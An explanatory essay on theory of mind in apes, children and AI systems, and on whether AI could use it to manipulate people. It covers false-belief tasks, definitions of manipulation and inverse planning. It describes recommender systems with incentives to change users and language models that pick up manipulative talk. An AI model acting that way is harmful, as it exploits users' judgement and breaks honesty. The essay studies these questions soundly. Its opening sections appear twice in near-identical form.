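# Theory of mind in AI systems and whether it could enable manipulation

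## What a theory of mind is, and what counts as manipulation

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, wants and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict their behaviour. For example, a person uses it when they see a neighbour patting her pockets on the doorstep and conclude that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists began to study the ability under this name in the late 1970s, first in apes and soon afterwards in children. Computer scientists took it up later, as language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) and other AI systems began to interact directly with people. A system that can tell what a person believes and wants could serve that person better, and perhaps also manipulate them better. Whether it could do so depends a good deal on what "theory of mind" and "manipulation" mean, and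 researchers have had trouble defining both.

### Where the term comes from

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the phrase "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They made the definition broad on purpose, so a creature could qualify even if it inferred only a few mental states and got many of them wrong.

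Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had taken part in laboratory tests for ten years. She watched short videotapes of a caged man trying to reach bananas that hung too high or lay behind a box. The trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. In later tests, she chose a photograph of a key for a man in a locked cage and one of a burning wick for a man shivering beside an unlit heater.

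Sarah's behaviour has three possible explanations. She may have been completing a familiar sequence, having seen people use keys before. She may have inferred that the man wanted the banana and knew how to get it, which is the explanation Premack and Woodruff favoured. Or she may have put herself in his place and picked what she would do there. They called this third explanation the empathy view, and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, because she would be attributing a goal to the man but no beliefs of his own. To test it, they filmed the banana problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and an acquaintance she did not care for, and offered her photographs of success and of mishaps such as falling over the box. She chose success eight times out of eight for the favourite and two times out of eight for the other man. This counts against the empathy view, because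 an animal that only imagined itself in the cage would have treated the two alike.

The study tested one animal in a small number of trials, and the result is better evidence that Sarah understood purposes than that she understood beliefs. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the research that followed and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and reported that the apes anticipate what a mistaken individual will do, so whether apes understand false beliefs remains an open question.

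### The false-belief task

A child can predict where a boy will look for his chocolate by thinking about where he believes it is, or only about where it really is. The two methods give different answers only when the boy is wrong, which is why false beliefs matter so much here.

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test of whether children can predict the action of a person who believes something untrue. Tests of this kind are called false-belief tasks. In the best-known version, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, children saw two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four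 to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Wimmer and Perner then continued the sketches by having the protagonist try either to tell a friend the truth about where the object is or to mislead a rival. Because he is mistaken about the location, his honest answer will send the friend to the wrong place, and his lie will send the rival to the right one. Children who had predicted his search correctly also worked this out 85% of the time. In a different story, a character makes a convenient false remark. Children of four to five recognised the lie only 28% of the time, while children of five to six did so 94% of the time.

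The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that the child has followed and remembered the story. Every child answered both correctly. The three groups answered the question about Sally's belief as follows.

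| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not measured | 23 (85%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |

The sixteen autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was, even in a second trial, when it was in the experimenter's pocket.

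*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to find the age at which children usually pass the false-belief task. At two and a half, children answered wrongly more than 80% of the time. At about three years eight months, half their answers were correct, and from four onwards they did better than chance. Each further year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94. Some changes to the task helped. For example, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled if the story said that someone had moved the object to trick the protagonist. But this helped children of all ages about equally, and it did not lift the youngest above chance. Young children were also just as bad at reporting a false belief they had held a minute earlier, so a lack of interest in Maxi is unlikely to explain their errors.

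Some researchers doubt that the task measures the underlying ability. Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that the child also has to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. A child could understand that beliefs can be false and still fail. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argue that infants attribute false beliefs as early as their second year, with support from tests that record where small children look instead of asking them for an answer. The meta-analysis is evidence against the idea that easier wording alone would reveal the skill in three-year-olds, but it covers tasks with explicit answers, so it cannot settle what infants' eye movements mean. Someone could also pass without the ability, by having learned how such stories go. This is a significant concern with language models, which now routinely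 pass the classic written versions.

The 1985 result also led to the much broader claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. A follow-up, *The autistic child’s theory of mind*, tested the minority of autistic children who pass the Sally-Anne task on harder questions and found them severely impaired on those. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, reject the claim and consider it harmful. They point to original findings that failed to replicate, and to theory-of-mind tasks that don't correlate with one another or account for autistic traits or social interaction.

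Autistic people do seem to have somewhat more difficulty, on average, inferring what others think and feel. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, which pooled studies using illustrated tasks, put the autistic deficit at about half a standard deviation, but it found deficits in every other condition it compared, and the one in schizophrenia was nearly twice as large. A gap of half a standard deviation leaves a great deal of overlap between groups and doesn't mean that autistic people lack theory of mind. Part of the gap may also depend on whose mind is being read. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* raises the possibility that autistic people have difficulty only with the minds of non-autistic people. The difficulty also seems to go both ways. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the general population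 video clips of people recounting emotional events, and the viewers found autistic narrators' emotions significantly harder to track.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and feelings

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. Suppose that Sally looks back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble to the box, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Anne's belief is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief, and we have to keep track of it to predict what Anne will do next, such as whether she will guard the box. Children typically understand first-order false beliefs by the age of four and second-order ones by six, according to *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test*, a study of mind-reading in autistic adults.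 Beliefs can in principle be nested indefinitely, though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

Theory of mind differs from empathy. Psychologists often divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which false-belief tasks measure, and an affective part, which is the recognition of emotions. Both are kinds of inference, whereas empathy, in the everyday sense, also involves feeling some of the other person's emotion. Inferring a feeling and sharing it can each happen without the other. A fraudster can see that a widower is lonely without sharing the feeling. A baby who starts to cry because another baby is crying shares a feeling, presumably without attributing it to anyone. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* reports criteria from Quesque and Rossetti, who for this reason accept a task as a measure of theory of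 mind only if it makes people attribute a mental state to someone else and keep it distinct from their own.

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. According to theory-theory, people hold a body of everyday psychological knowledge (that people who have not seen a thing moved will think it is still there, that disappointed people are sad) and reason from it much as they reason about the weather. According to simulation theory, people imagine being in the other person's position and attribute to that person what they themselves would think or want there. Premack and Woodruff found it difficult to keep the two apart. To simulate a three-year-old, rather than oneself in a three-year-old's position, one must already know what a three-year-old knows, so simulation needs a theory to start from. An AI system may depend more on theory,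 since it has no hunger or childhood of its own to draw on, though it may have been trained on many descriptions of both.

### Predicting people and telling their wants from their mistakes

Theory of mind has two uses. One is to work out what a person believes and predict what they will do. The other is to judge which of their actions express what they want and which are mistakes. In daily life people do both at once and hardly notice the difference, but a system could be excellent at prediction and still be unable to tell which actions are mistakes.

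The false-belief task tests prediction. The child learns from the story that the marble is Sally's and that she is looking for it, so her trip to the basket is plainly an error. Someone who saw only footage of a woman opening an empty basket and closing it again couldn't tell whether she expected a marble or wanted to make sure the basket was empty. An observer who had watched her do this every afternoon for a year could predict the next visit to the minute and still not know why she opens the basket.

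Sarah had to see the man in the cage as failing to reach a banana, not as stretching for its own sake. People make such judgements from a young age. Andrew Meltzoff found that 18-month-old infants who had watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object would carry out the intended act themselves. By two or three, children can tell whether an experimenter marked a box on purpose or by accident. In these cases, though, the goal is obvious and the failure is visible. The judgement is harder when a man who has told his friends that he is giving up smoking lights a cigarette after dinner. His wife may have been certain that he would, but predicting it correctly doesn't settle whether the cigarette is what he wants or a lapse from what he wants.

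Premack and Woodruff touched on something close to this. They wrote that when Sarah picks a photograph, she might be answering any of three questions: what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. Adults move easily between these questions, and the experiments could not show which one Sarah had in mind. The "should" question is closest to the judgement about mistakes, because what the man should do depends on what he is after. In a later reappraisal, quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001), Premack spoke of using states of mind to explain behaviour as well as to predict it, and imagined an ape wondering of another, "What does he really want?" Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing what someone really wants from what they happen to choose. A recommender system (an algorithm that chooses which videos or posts a person sees) can do well for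 its owner by predicting clicks, but an assistant that is supposed to act for the person needs to know which of those clicks the person would stand by.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement. Suppose I do not want you to board a plane. I can argue that the trip is a waste of your money, which is fair persuasion. I can falsely tell you that the airline has cancelled the flight, which is deception. Or I can talk at length about recent plane crashes, all of them real, which is manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives this last example and treats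 deception as a special case of manipulation, because one can play on a person's fears without telling them anything false. Coercion removes a person's acceptable options but leaves their judgement intact, as when I threaten you until staying at home is the only acceptable option left.

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that manipulate people even though no designer intended it. They find no agreed definition of manipulation, and organise the disagreement around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

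A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender system might choose posts for a user and be rewarded for the time the user spends on them. Today's posts affect the user's mood, tastes and habits tomorrow, which in turn affect tomorrow's reward. A system that maximises its total reward over many days can therefore gain reward by changing the user. Researchers who draw these effects as diagrams call this an instrumental control incentive. The time horizon matters because nobody becomes addicted in a single step, but a system that optimises over months could make a user addicted. The incentive alone is not manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without this incentive, since a language model can learn manipulative language by imitating the novels and web pages in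 its training data.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. I think this is a little too neat, because a person can see exactly what a flatterer is doing and still give in.

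## What a theory of mind is, and what counts as manipulation

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, wants and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict their behaviour. People use it when they see a neighbour patting her pockets on the doorstep and conclude that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists began to study the ability under this name in the late 1970s, first in apes and soon afterwards in children. Computer scientists took it up later, as language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) and other AI systems began to deal with people directly. A system that can tell what a person believes and wants could serve that person better, and perhaps also manipulate them better. Whether it could do so depends a good deal on what "theory of mind" and "manipulation" mean, and researchers have had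 trouble defining both.

### Where the term comes from

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the phrase "theory of mind" when they asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself and ...". They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. They deliberately set a low bar, so a creature could infer only a few mental states, get many of them wrong, and still qualify.

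Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had been tested in the laboratory for ten years. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that hung too high or lay behind a box. The trainer paused the tape, gave her two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. She later matched a key to a person in a locked cage, and a burning wick to a person shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

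Sarah may have been completing a familiar sequence, having seen people use such things before. She may also have understood that the man wanted the banana and knew how to get it, the explanation Premack and Woodruff favoured. Or she may have put herself in his place and picked what she would do there. Premack and Woodruff called this the empathy view, and described it as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, since it credits the man with a goal but no beliefs. To test it, they filmed the banana problems with two actors, Sarah's favourite trainer and an acquaintance she disliked, and offered her photographs of success and of mishaps such as falling over the box. She chose success eight times out of eight for the favourite and twice out of eight for the other man. This counts against the empathy view, because she would have treated both men alike if she had only been imagining herself in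 the cage.

The study tested one animal in a small number of trials, and the result tells us more about Sarah's understanding of purposes than of beliefs. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the next thirty years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but none that they understand false beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and reported that the apes anticipate what a mistaken individual will do, so whether apes understand false beliefs remains an open question.

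### The false-belief task

A child can predict where a boy will look for his chocolate by thinking about where the boy believes it is, or only about where it really is. These two methods give different answers only when the boy is wrong about where it is, which is why false beliefs matter so much here.

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict the action of a person who believes something untrue. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built one in 1983. In the best-known version, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. Maxi then comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for it. The study's abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, gives results for children who saw two such sketches. None of the three- to four-year-olds got both right, compared with 57% of those aged four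 to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Wimmer and Perner then extended the sketches to cover deception. The protagonist, who is mistaken about where the object is, now wants either to tell a friend the truth or to mislead a rival. His honest answer will therefore send the friend to the wrong place, and his lie will send the rival to the right one. Children who had correctly predicted where he would search also worked this out 85% of the time. In a different story, one character makes a convenient false remark. Children aged four to five recognised the lie only 28% of the time, compared with 94% for those aged five to six.

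Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, introduced the version most people now know. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Two control questions, about where the marble is now and where it was at first, check that the child has followed and remembered the story. Every child answered both correctly. The three groups' results on the question about Sally's belief were as follows.

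| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not measured | 23 (85%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |

All sixteen autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was, even in a second trial when it was in the experimenter's pocket, so they were not pointing at random.

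*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies to estimate when children usually pass. At two and a half, children answer wrongly more than 80% of the time. They are right about half the time at about three years eight months, and do better than chance from four onwards. Each further year of age multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.94. Some changes to the task helped. For example, making clear that someone had moved the object to trick the protagonist nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. But this helped younger and older children about equally, so answers still improved with age in the same way. Young children were also just as bad at reporting a false belief they had held themselves a moment earlier, which makes it hard to attribute their errors to a lack of interest in Maxi.

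Not everyone accepts that the task measures the underlying ability. Bloom and German (2000) pointed out that it also requires the child to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. A child could understand that beliefs can be false and still fail. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argue that infants attribute false beliefs as early as their second year, a view supported by tests that record where small children look instead of asking them for an answer. The meta-analysis covers tasks with explicit answers, so it cannot settle what infants' eye movements mean. Someone could also pass without the ability, by having learned how such stories go. This concern applies with some force to language models, which now routinely pass the classic written versions.

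The 1985 result also led to a much broader claim, that autistic people lack a theory of mind. A follow-up, *The autistic child's theory of mind*, gave harder questions to the minority who pass the simpler task and found them severely impaired on those questions. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory*, reject the claim altogether. They point to original findings that failed to replicate, and to theory-of-mind tasks that neither relate to one another nor account for autistic traits or social interaction. They also consider the claim harmful.

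Autistic people do seem to have more difficulty with theory of mind on average. *Mentalizing impairments across 11 psychiatric conditions*, which pooled studies using illustrated tasks, put the autistic deficit at about half a standard deviation, but it also found deficits in every other condition, with one nearly twice as large in schizophrenia. A gap of half a standard deviation leaves a great deal of overlap between groups and is far from an absence of theory of mind. Part of the gap may also depend on whose mind is being read. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* raises the possibility that autistic people have difficulty only with the minds of non-autistic people. The difficulty seems to run the other way as well. In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) showed members of the general population video clips of people recounting emotional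 events, and the viewers found autistic narrators' emotions significantly harder to track.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and feelings

Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. Now suppose that Sally looks back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble to the box, and that Anne does not notice her watching. Sally knows the marble is in the box, but Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Anne's belief is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief, and predicting what she will do next, such as whether she will guard the box, requires keeping track of it. Children typically understand first-order false beliefs by age four and second-order ones by age six, according to *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” Test*, a study of mind-reading in autistic men and women. The nesting can continue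 indefinitely in principle, but Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

Working out what someone thinks is different from sharing what they feel. Psychologists often divide theory of mind into a cognitive part, which false-belief tasks measure, and an affective part, the recognition of emotions. Both are kinds of inference, whereas empathy, in the everyday sense, also involves feeling something of the emotion oneself. A fraudster can recognize that a widower is lonely without sharing the feeling. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares a feeling, presumably without attributing it to anyone. Quesque and Rossetti therefore accept a task as a measure of theory of mind only if it makes people attribute a mental state to someone else and keep it distinct from their own, as *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*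 reports.

Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people work out what others think and feel. According to theory-theory, people have everyday psychological knowledge (that someone who did not see the marble move will think it is still there, that disappointed people are sad) and reason from it much as they reason about the weather. According to simulation theory, people use their own mind as a model by imagining themselves in the other person's position, seeing what they would think or want there, and ascribing the result to that person. Premack and Woodruff found it difficult to keep such accounts separate. To simulate a three-year-old, rather than just imagine oneself in the child's position, one must already know what a three-year-old knows, so simulation needs a theory to start from. An AI system may rely more on theory, since it has no hunger or childhood of its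 own to draw on, though its training text may include many descriptions of both.

### Predicting people, and telling their wants from their mistakes

Theory of mind has two uses. The first is prediction, which means working out what a person believes and what they will do. The second is judging which of the person's actions express what they want and which are mistakes. In daily life people do both at once and hardly notice the difference, but a system could be excellent at prediction and still be unable to tell which actions are mistakes.

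The false-belief task tests prediction. The child learns from the story that the marble is Sally's and that she is looking for it, so her trip to the basket is plainly an error. Someone who saw only footage of a woman opening an empty basket and closing it again could not tell whether she expected a marble or wanted to make sure the basket was empty. An observer who had watched her do this every afternoon for a year could predict the next visit to the minute and still not know her reason.

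People make such judgements from an early age. Andrew Meltzoff found that 18-month-old infants who had watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object could carry out the intended act. By two or three, children can tell whether an experimenter marked a box on purpose or by accident. If Premack and Woodruff are right, the chimpanzee Sarah made a similar judgement when she saw the man in the cage as failing to reach a banana rather than stretching for enjoyment. In these cases, the goal is obvious and the failure is visible. The goal is less clear when a man who has told his friends that he is giving up smoking lights a cigarette after dinner. His wife may have been certain that he would, but her correct prediction does not show whether the cigarette is what he wants or a lapse from what he wants.

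Premack and Woodruff touched on something similar when they wrote that Sarah, in picking a photograph, might be answering any of three questions: what the man would do, what he should do, or what she would like to see him do. Adults seem to switch easily between these, and the experiments could not establish which one Sarah was answering. The "should" question is closest to the judgement about mistakes, because what the man should do depends on what he wants. In a later reappraisal, which *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes, Premack discussed using states of mind to explain behaviour as well as to predict it, and imagined an ape wondering about another, "What does he really want?" That question is difficult mostly because what someone does may not show what they really want. A recommender system (an algorithm that chooses which videos or posts a person sees) can do well for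 its owner by predicting clicks, but an assistant that acts on the person's behalf needs to know which of those clicks the person would stand by.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting or bypassing a person's judgement. Suppose a woman does not want her brother to board a plane. She can argue that the trip is a waste of his money, which is fair persuasion. She can tell him that the airline has cancelled the flight, which is deception. Or she can talk at length about real, recent plane crashes, which manipulates him by playing on his fears without telling him anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and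 colleagues, 2023), the source of the crash example, treats deception as a special case of manipulation because manipulation can also work without falsehoods. If she threatens him until staying at home is the only acceptable option left, that is coercion, which differs from manipulation because his judgement still works when he decides to stay.

Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it. They find no agreed definition of manipulation, and organise the disagreement around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

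A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, a recommender system might choose posts for a user and be rewarded for the time the user spends on them. Today's posts affect the user's mood, tastes and habits, which in turn affect tomorrow's reward. If the system maximises its total reward over many days, it can therefore gain reward by choosing posts that change the user. Researchers who diagram such effects call this an instrumental control incentive. The time horizon matters because nobody becomes addicted in a single step, but a system that optimises over months could make a user addicted. An incentive does not amount to manipulation, however, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without this kind of incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative talk by imitating the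 novels and web pages in its training data.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. This is a little too simple, since a person may see exactly what a flatterer is doing and still give in. Covertness is also hard to measure. The obvious method is to ask people whether they noticed the influence, but the question itself may prompt them to say they did, and even the designers of a complex model may not know what there was to notice.

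Harm seems to be the most important feature of manipulation and the hardest to define. Changing the default on organ-donor forms raises registrations by relying on people's inertia, and many would call the result good. One proposal counts an action as harmful to a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this to a recommender system requires comparing the user with how she would have turned out without it, but it is unclear whether the alternative is a chronological feed, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. Her views might have hardened anyway. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But a tutoring program is meant to change what pupils believe, so this definition would include one that orders mathematics exercises to help them learn faster.

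### Whether manipulation needs intent

Philosophers disagree about the remaining feature, intent. The 2019 definition by Susser and colleagues, which Carroll and colleagues quote, requires the manipulator to intentionally and covertly target weaknesses in another person's decision-making. Marcia Baron (2014) requires only that the manipulator aim at some result and be reckless about how to get it, without necessarily being aware of any intention to manipulate. For example, a salesman might want a sale and not care whether his patter gives the customer a reason to buy or merely wears her down. On a view like Baron's, his indifference to her reasons is enough to make this manipulation, even though he has no plan to bypass her judgement.

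Both views have some merit. If manipulation doesn't require intent, it is hard to distinguish a manipulator from a tactless friend whose remark about plane crashes happens to frighten someone into staying home. But few people think of their own conduct as manipulation, and a customer worn down by a salesman has lost the same thing whatever the salesman intended.

Applying the idea to machines requires a notion of intent that does not rely on awareness. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour makes sense as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective. They add that this definition makes no claim about whether the system has a theory of mind and does not excuse its designers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a more exact definition, under which an action is intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could expect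 to do no better with any of them, given its own model of the world and its own utility function (its ranking of outcomes). But nobody can simply read a language model's utility function or its model of the world. A behavioural test may be more practical. Researchers could change the circumstances so that the old tactic stops working, then see whether the system finds another way to keep its influence over the person. If it does, planning is the more likely explanation.

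Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random, and one of them may happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. That single accident would count as manipulation under a definition without intent, and Carroll and colleagues consider this too lax. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their 2021 definition of manipulation for language-using systems. Their conditions include whether the person's response benefits the system and whether the influence bypassed rational deliberation, and they concede that the definition might cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

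The influence of some current systems may be better described as reckless than as planned or accidental. A recommender system that maximises viewing time does so regardless of whether the viewer has a reason to keep watching, which is a clear case of indifference. A defender of the stricter view can reply that only something capable of caring can be faulted for indifference, and that the recklessness belongs to the company that chose the objective.

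## Why data on behaviour do not reveal what people want

Most of what an AI system can learn about a particular person comes from what that person has done, such as the videos they watched to the end, the things they bought and the messages they answered. Any method of inferring what the person wants from this data needs an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. If that assumption is wrong, the system will be wrong about what the person wants, and more data of the same kind may never expose the error. This problem affects what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want, which Paul Samuelson put forward in an early form in 1938. It also affects a similar approach in computer science, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for the reward function (a numerical score for each thing the person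 might do) that would best explain it.

### Working back from actions to wants

A woman walking down the street suddenly turns round and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use this example in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to ask how an onlooker decides between such explanations. They propose that the onlooker uses inverse planning, working back from the observed actions to the beliefs and preferences that would explain them.

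The onlooker starts by assuming a planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Baker and colleagues tested their idea on dots that move through mazes. In their planner, each step carries a small penalty until the dot reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational dot would take the shortest route. To allow for mistakes, they assumed that the dot only tends to choose the better action. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × value), where an action has a higher value if it leads to the goal with a smaller total penalty, and β sets how reliably the dot picks the best action. At β = 0 the dot moves at random, and at a very high β it almost never takes a wrong turn. Researchers call this assumption noisy rationality.

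Next, the onlooker takes each possible goal in turn and computes how likely the observed steps would be if the dot had that goal. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with how plausible each goal was to begin with:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal becomes more probable if it was plausible at the start and makes the observed actions likely.

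To find out whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving past a wall towards one of three marked goals. They told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien pursuing a goal, paused the animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Participants were unsure at first and became more confident as they saw more of the path. They also took into account what the dot had not done. When the wall had a gap but the dot went round the wall anyway, they thought the goal just behind the wall was less likely, since the dot could have reached it faster through the gap. A version of the model in which goals occasionally change predicted the average ratings very accurately.

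The result is good evidence about how people attribute goals, but weaker evidence that those attributions are correct outside a maze, because the cover story had already told participants that the aliens were pursuing goals and which goals were possible. Baker and colleagues describe the general problem as ill-posed, meaning that the observations alone do not fix the answer, and say that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of other minds. In their simplest model, for example, a detour can only mean that the dot is a careless planner with a low β. In another model the same detour can mean a change of goal, and in a third it can mean an errand on the way.

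### One record, opposite wants

Suppose a system records what a woman does on evenings when there is a bowl of crisps in front of her, and finds that she eats them 73% of the time. Let d be how much she wants to eat them, with a negative number meaning that she would rather not. Let β be how rationally she acts on her wants, and b the pull of temptation, which makes her more likely to eat whether she wants to or not. The chance that she eats is then

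1 / (1 + exp(−(βd + b)))

An inverse planner that ignores temptation would set β = 1 and b = 0. Suppose it starts with even odds that she wants the crisps (d = 1) or would rather not have them (d = −1). Each evening she eats them multiplies the odds that she wants them by about 2.7, and each evening she abstains divides the odds by the same number. After eleven evenings, eight of them with crisps, the odds are about 148 to 1 that she wants them.

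Now suppose that the inverse planner had assumed a strong temptation, with b = 2. From the same eleven evenings and the same rule, it would conclude with odds of about 22 to 1 that she would rather not eat them. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The planner that the system assumed at the outset decided the answer, and the full record of 73% is no help in choosing between the planners:

| Explanation | d | β | b | βd + b | Chance of eating |
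|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the crisps and acts on it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| She would rather not, but gives in to temptation | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| She would rather not, and tends to do the opposite of what she wants | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

Observing more evenings would not help either, because the record determines only the sum βd + b. After 10,000 evenings, or about 27 years, the system could estimate this sum to within about 0.05, but all three explanations would still fit the record equally well.

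An observer might try changing the situation. If someone moves the crisps to a cupboard and the woman now eats them on only 27% of evenings, temptation seems to have been responsible before. Without the bowl in front of her, b falls to zero, leaving only her wish not to eat. But someone who believes that she loves crisps can reply that she can't be bothered to get up. Laziness would then be a pull in the other direction, with d = 1 and b = −2, which also gives 27%. Most of us would have a view about which explanation is right, but we would get it from what we already know about crisps, cupboards and people. No change to the kitchen could distinguish the first explanation from the third, because reversing the signs of both β and d leaves their product unchanged.

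### Any wants fit any behaviour

The crisps example is one case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which contains all her rationality, irrationality and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy π, which is what she does in each situation, so p(R) = π. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π perfectly. The observer can then predict everything she will do and has nothing further to learn from watching her, but it still has to work out which p and R produced her behaviour.

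Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives, including R. In the example, this would be a woman who eats crisps on 73% of evenings out of habit, and would do so whether she loved them, hated them or had never thought about them. We can say the same of any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

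Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards, but the kinds they knew about are less serious than the doubt that comes from irrationality. Doubling every reward does not change what a person should do, so uncertainty about the scale is harmless. Two different goals may also lead to the same action in one place, as when a man walking north could be heading for the bank or the bakery, but an observer can tell such goals apart by watching a rational person in enough different places. More observation cannot remove the doubt that comes from irrationality, because π already covers what the person does in every situation.

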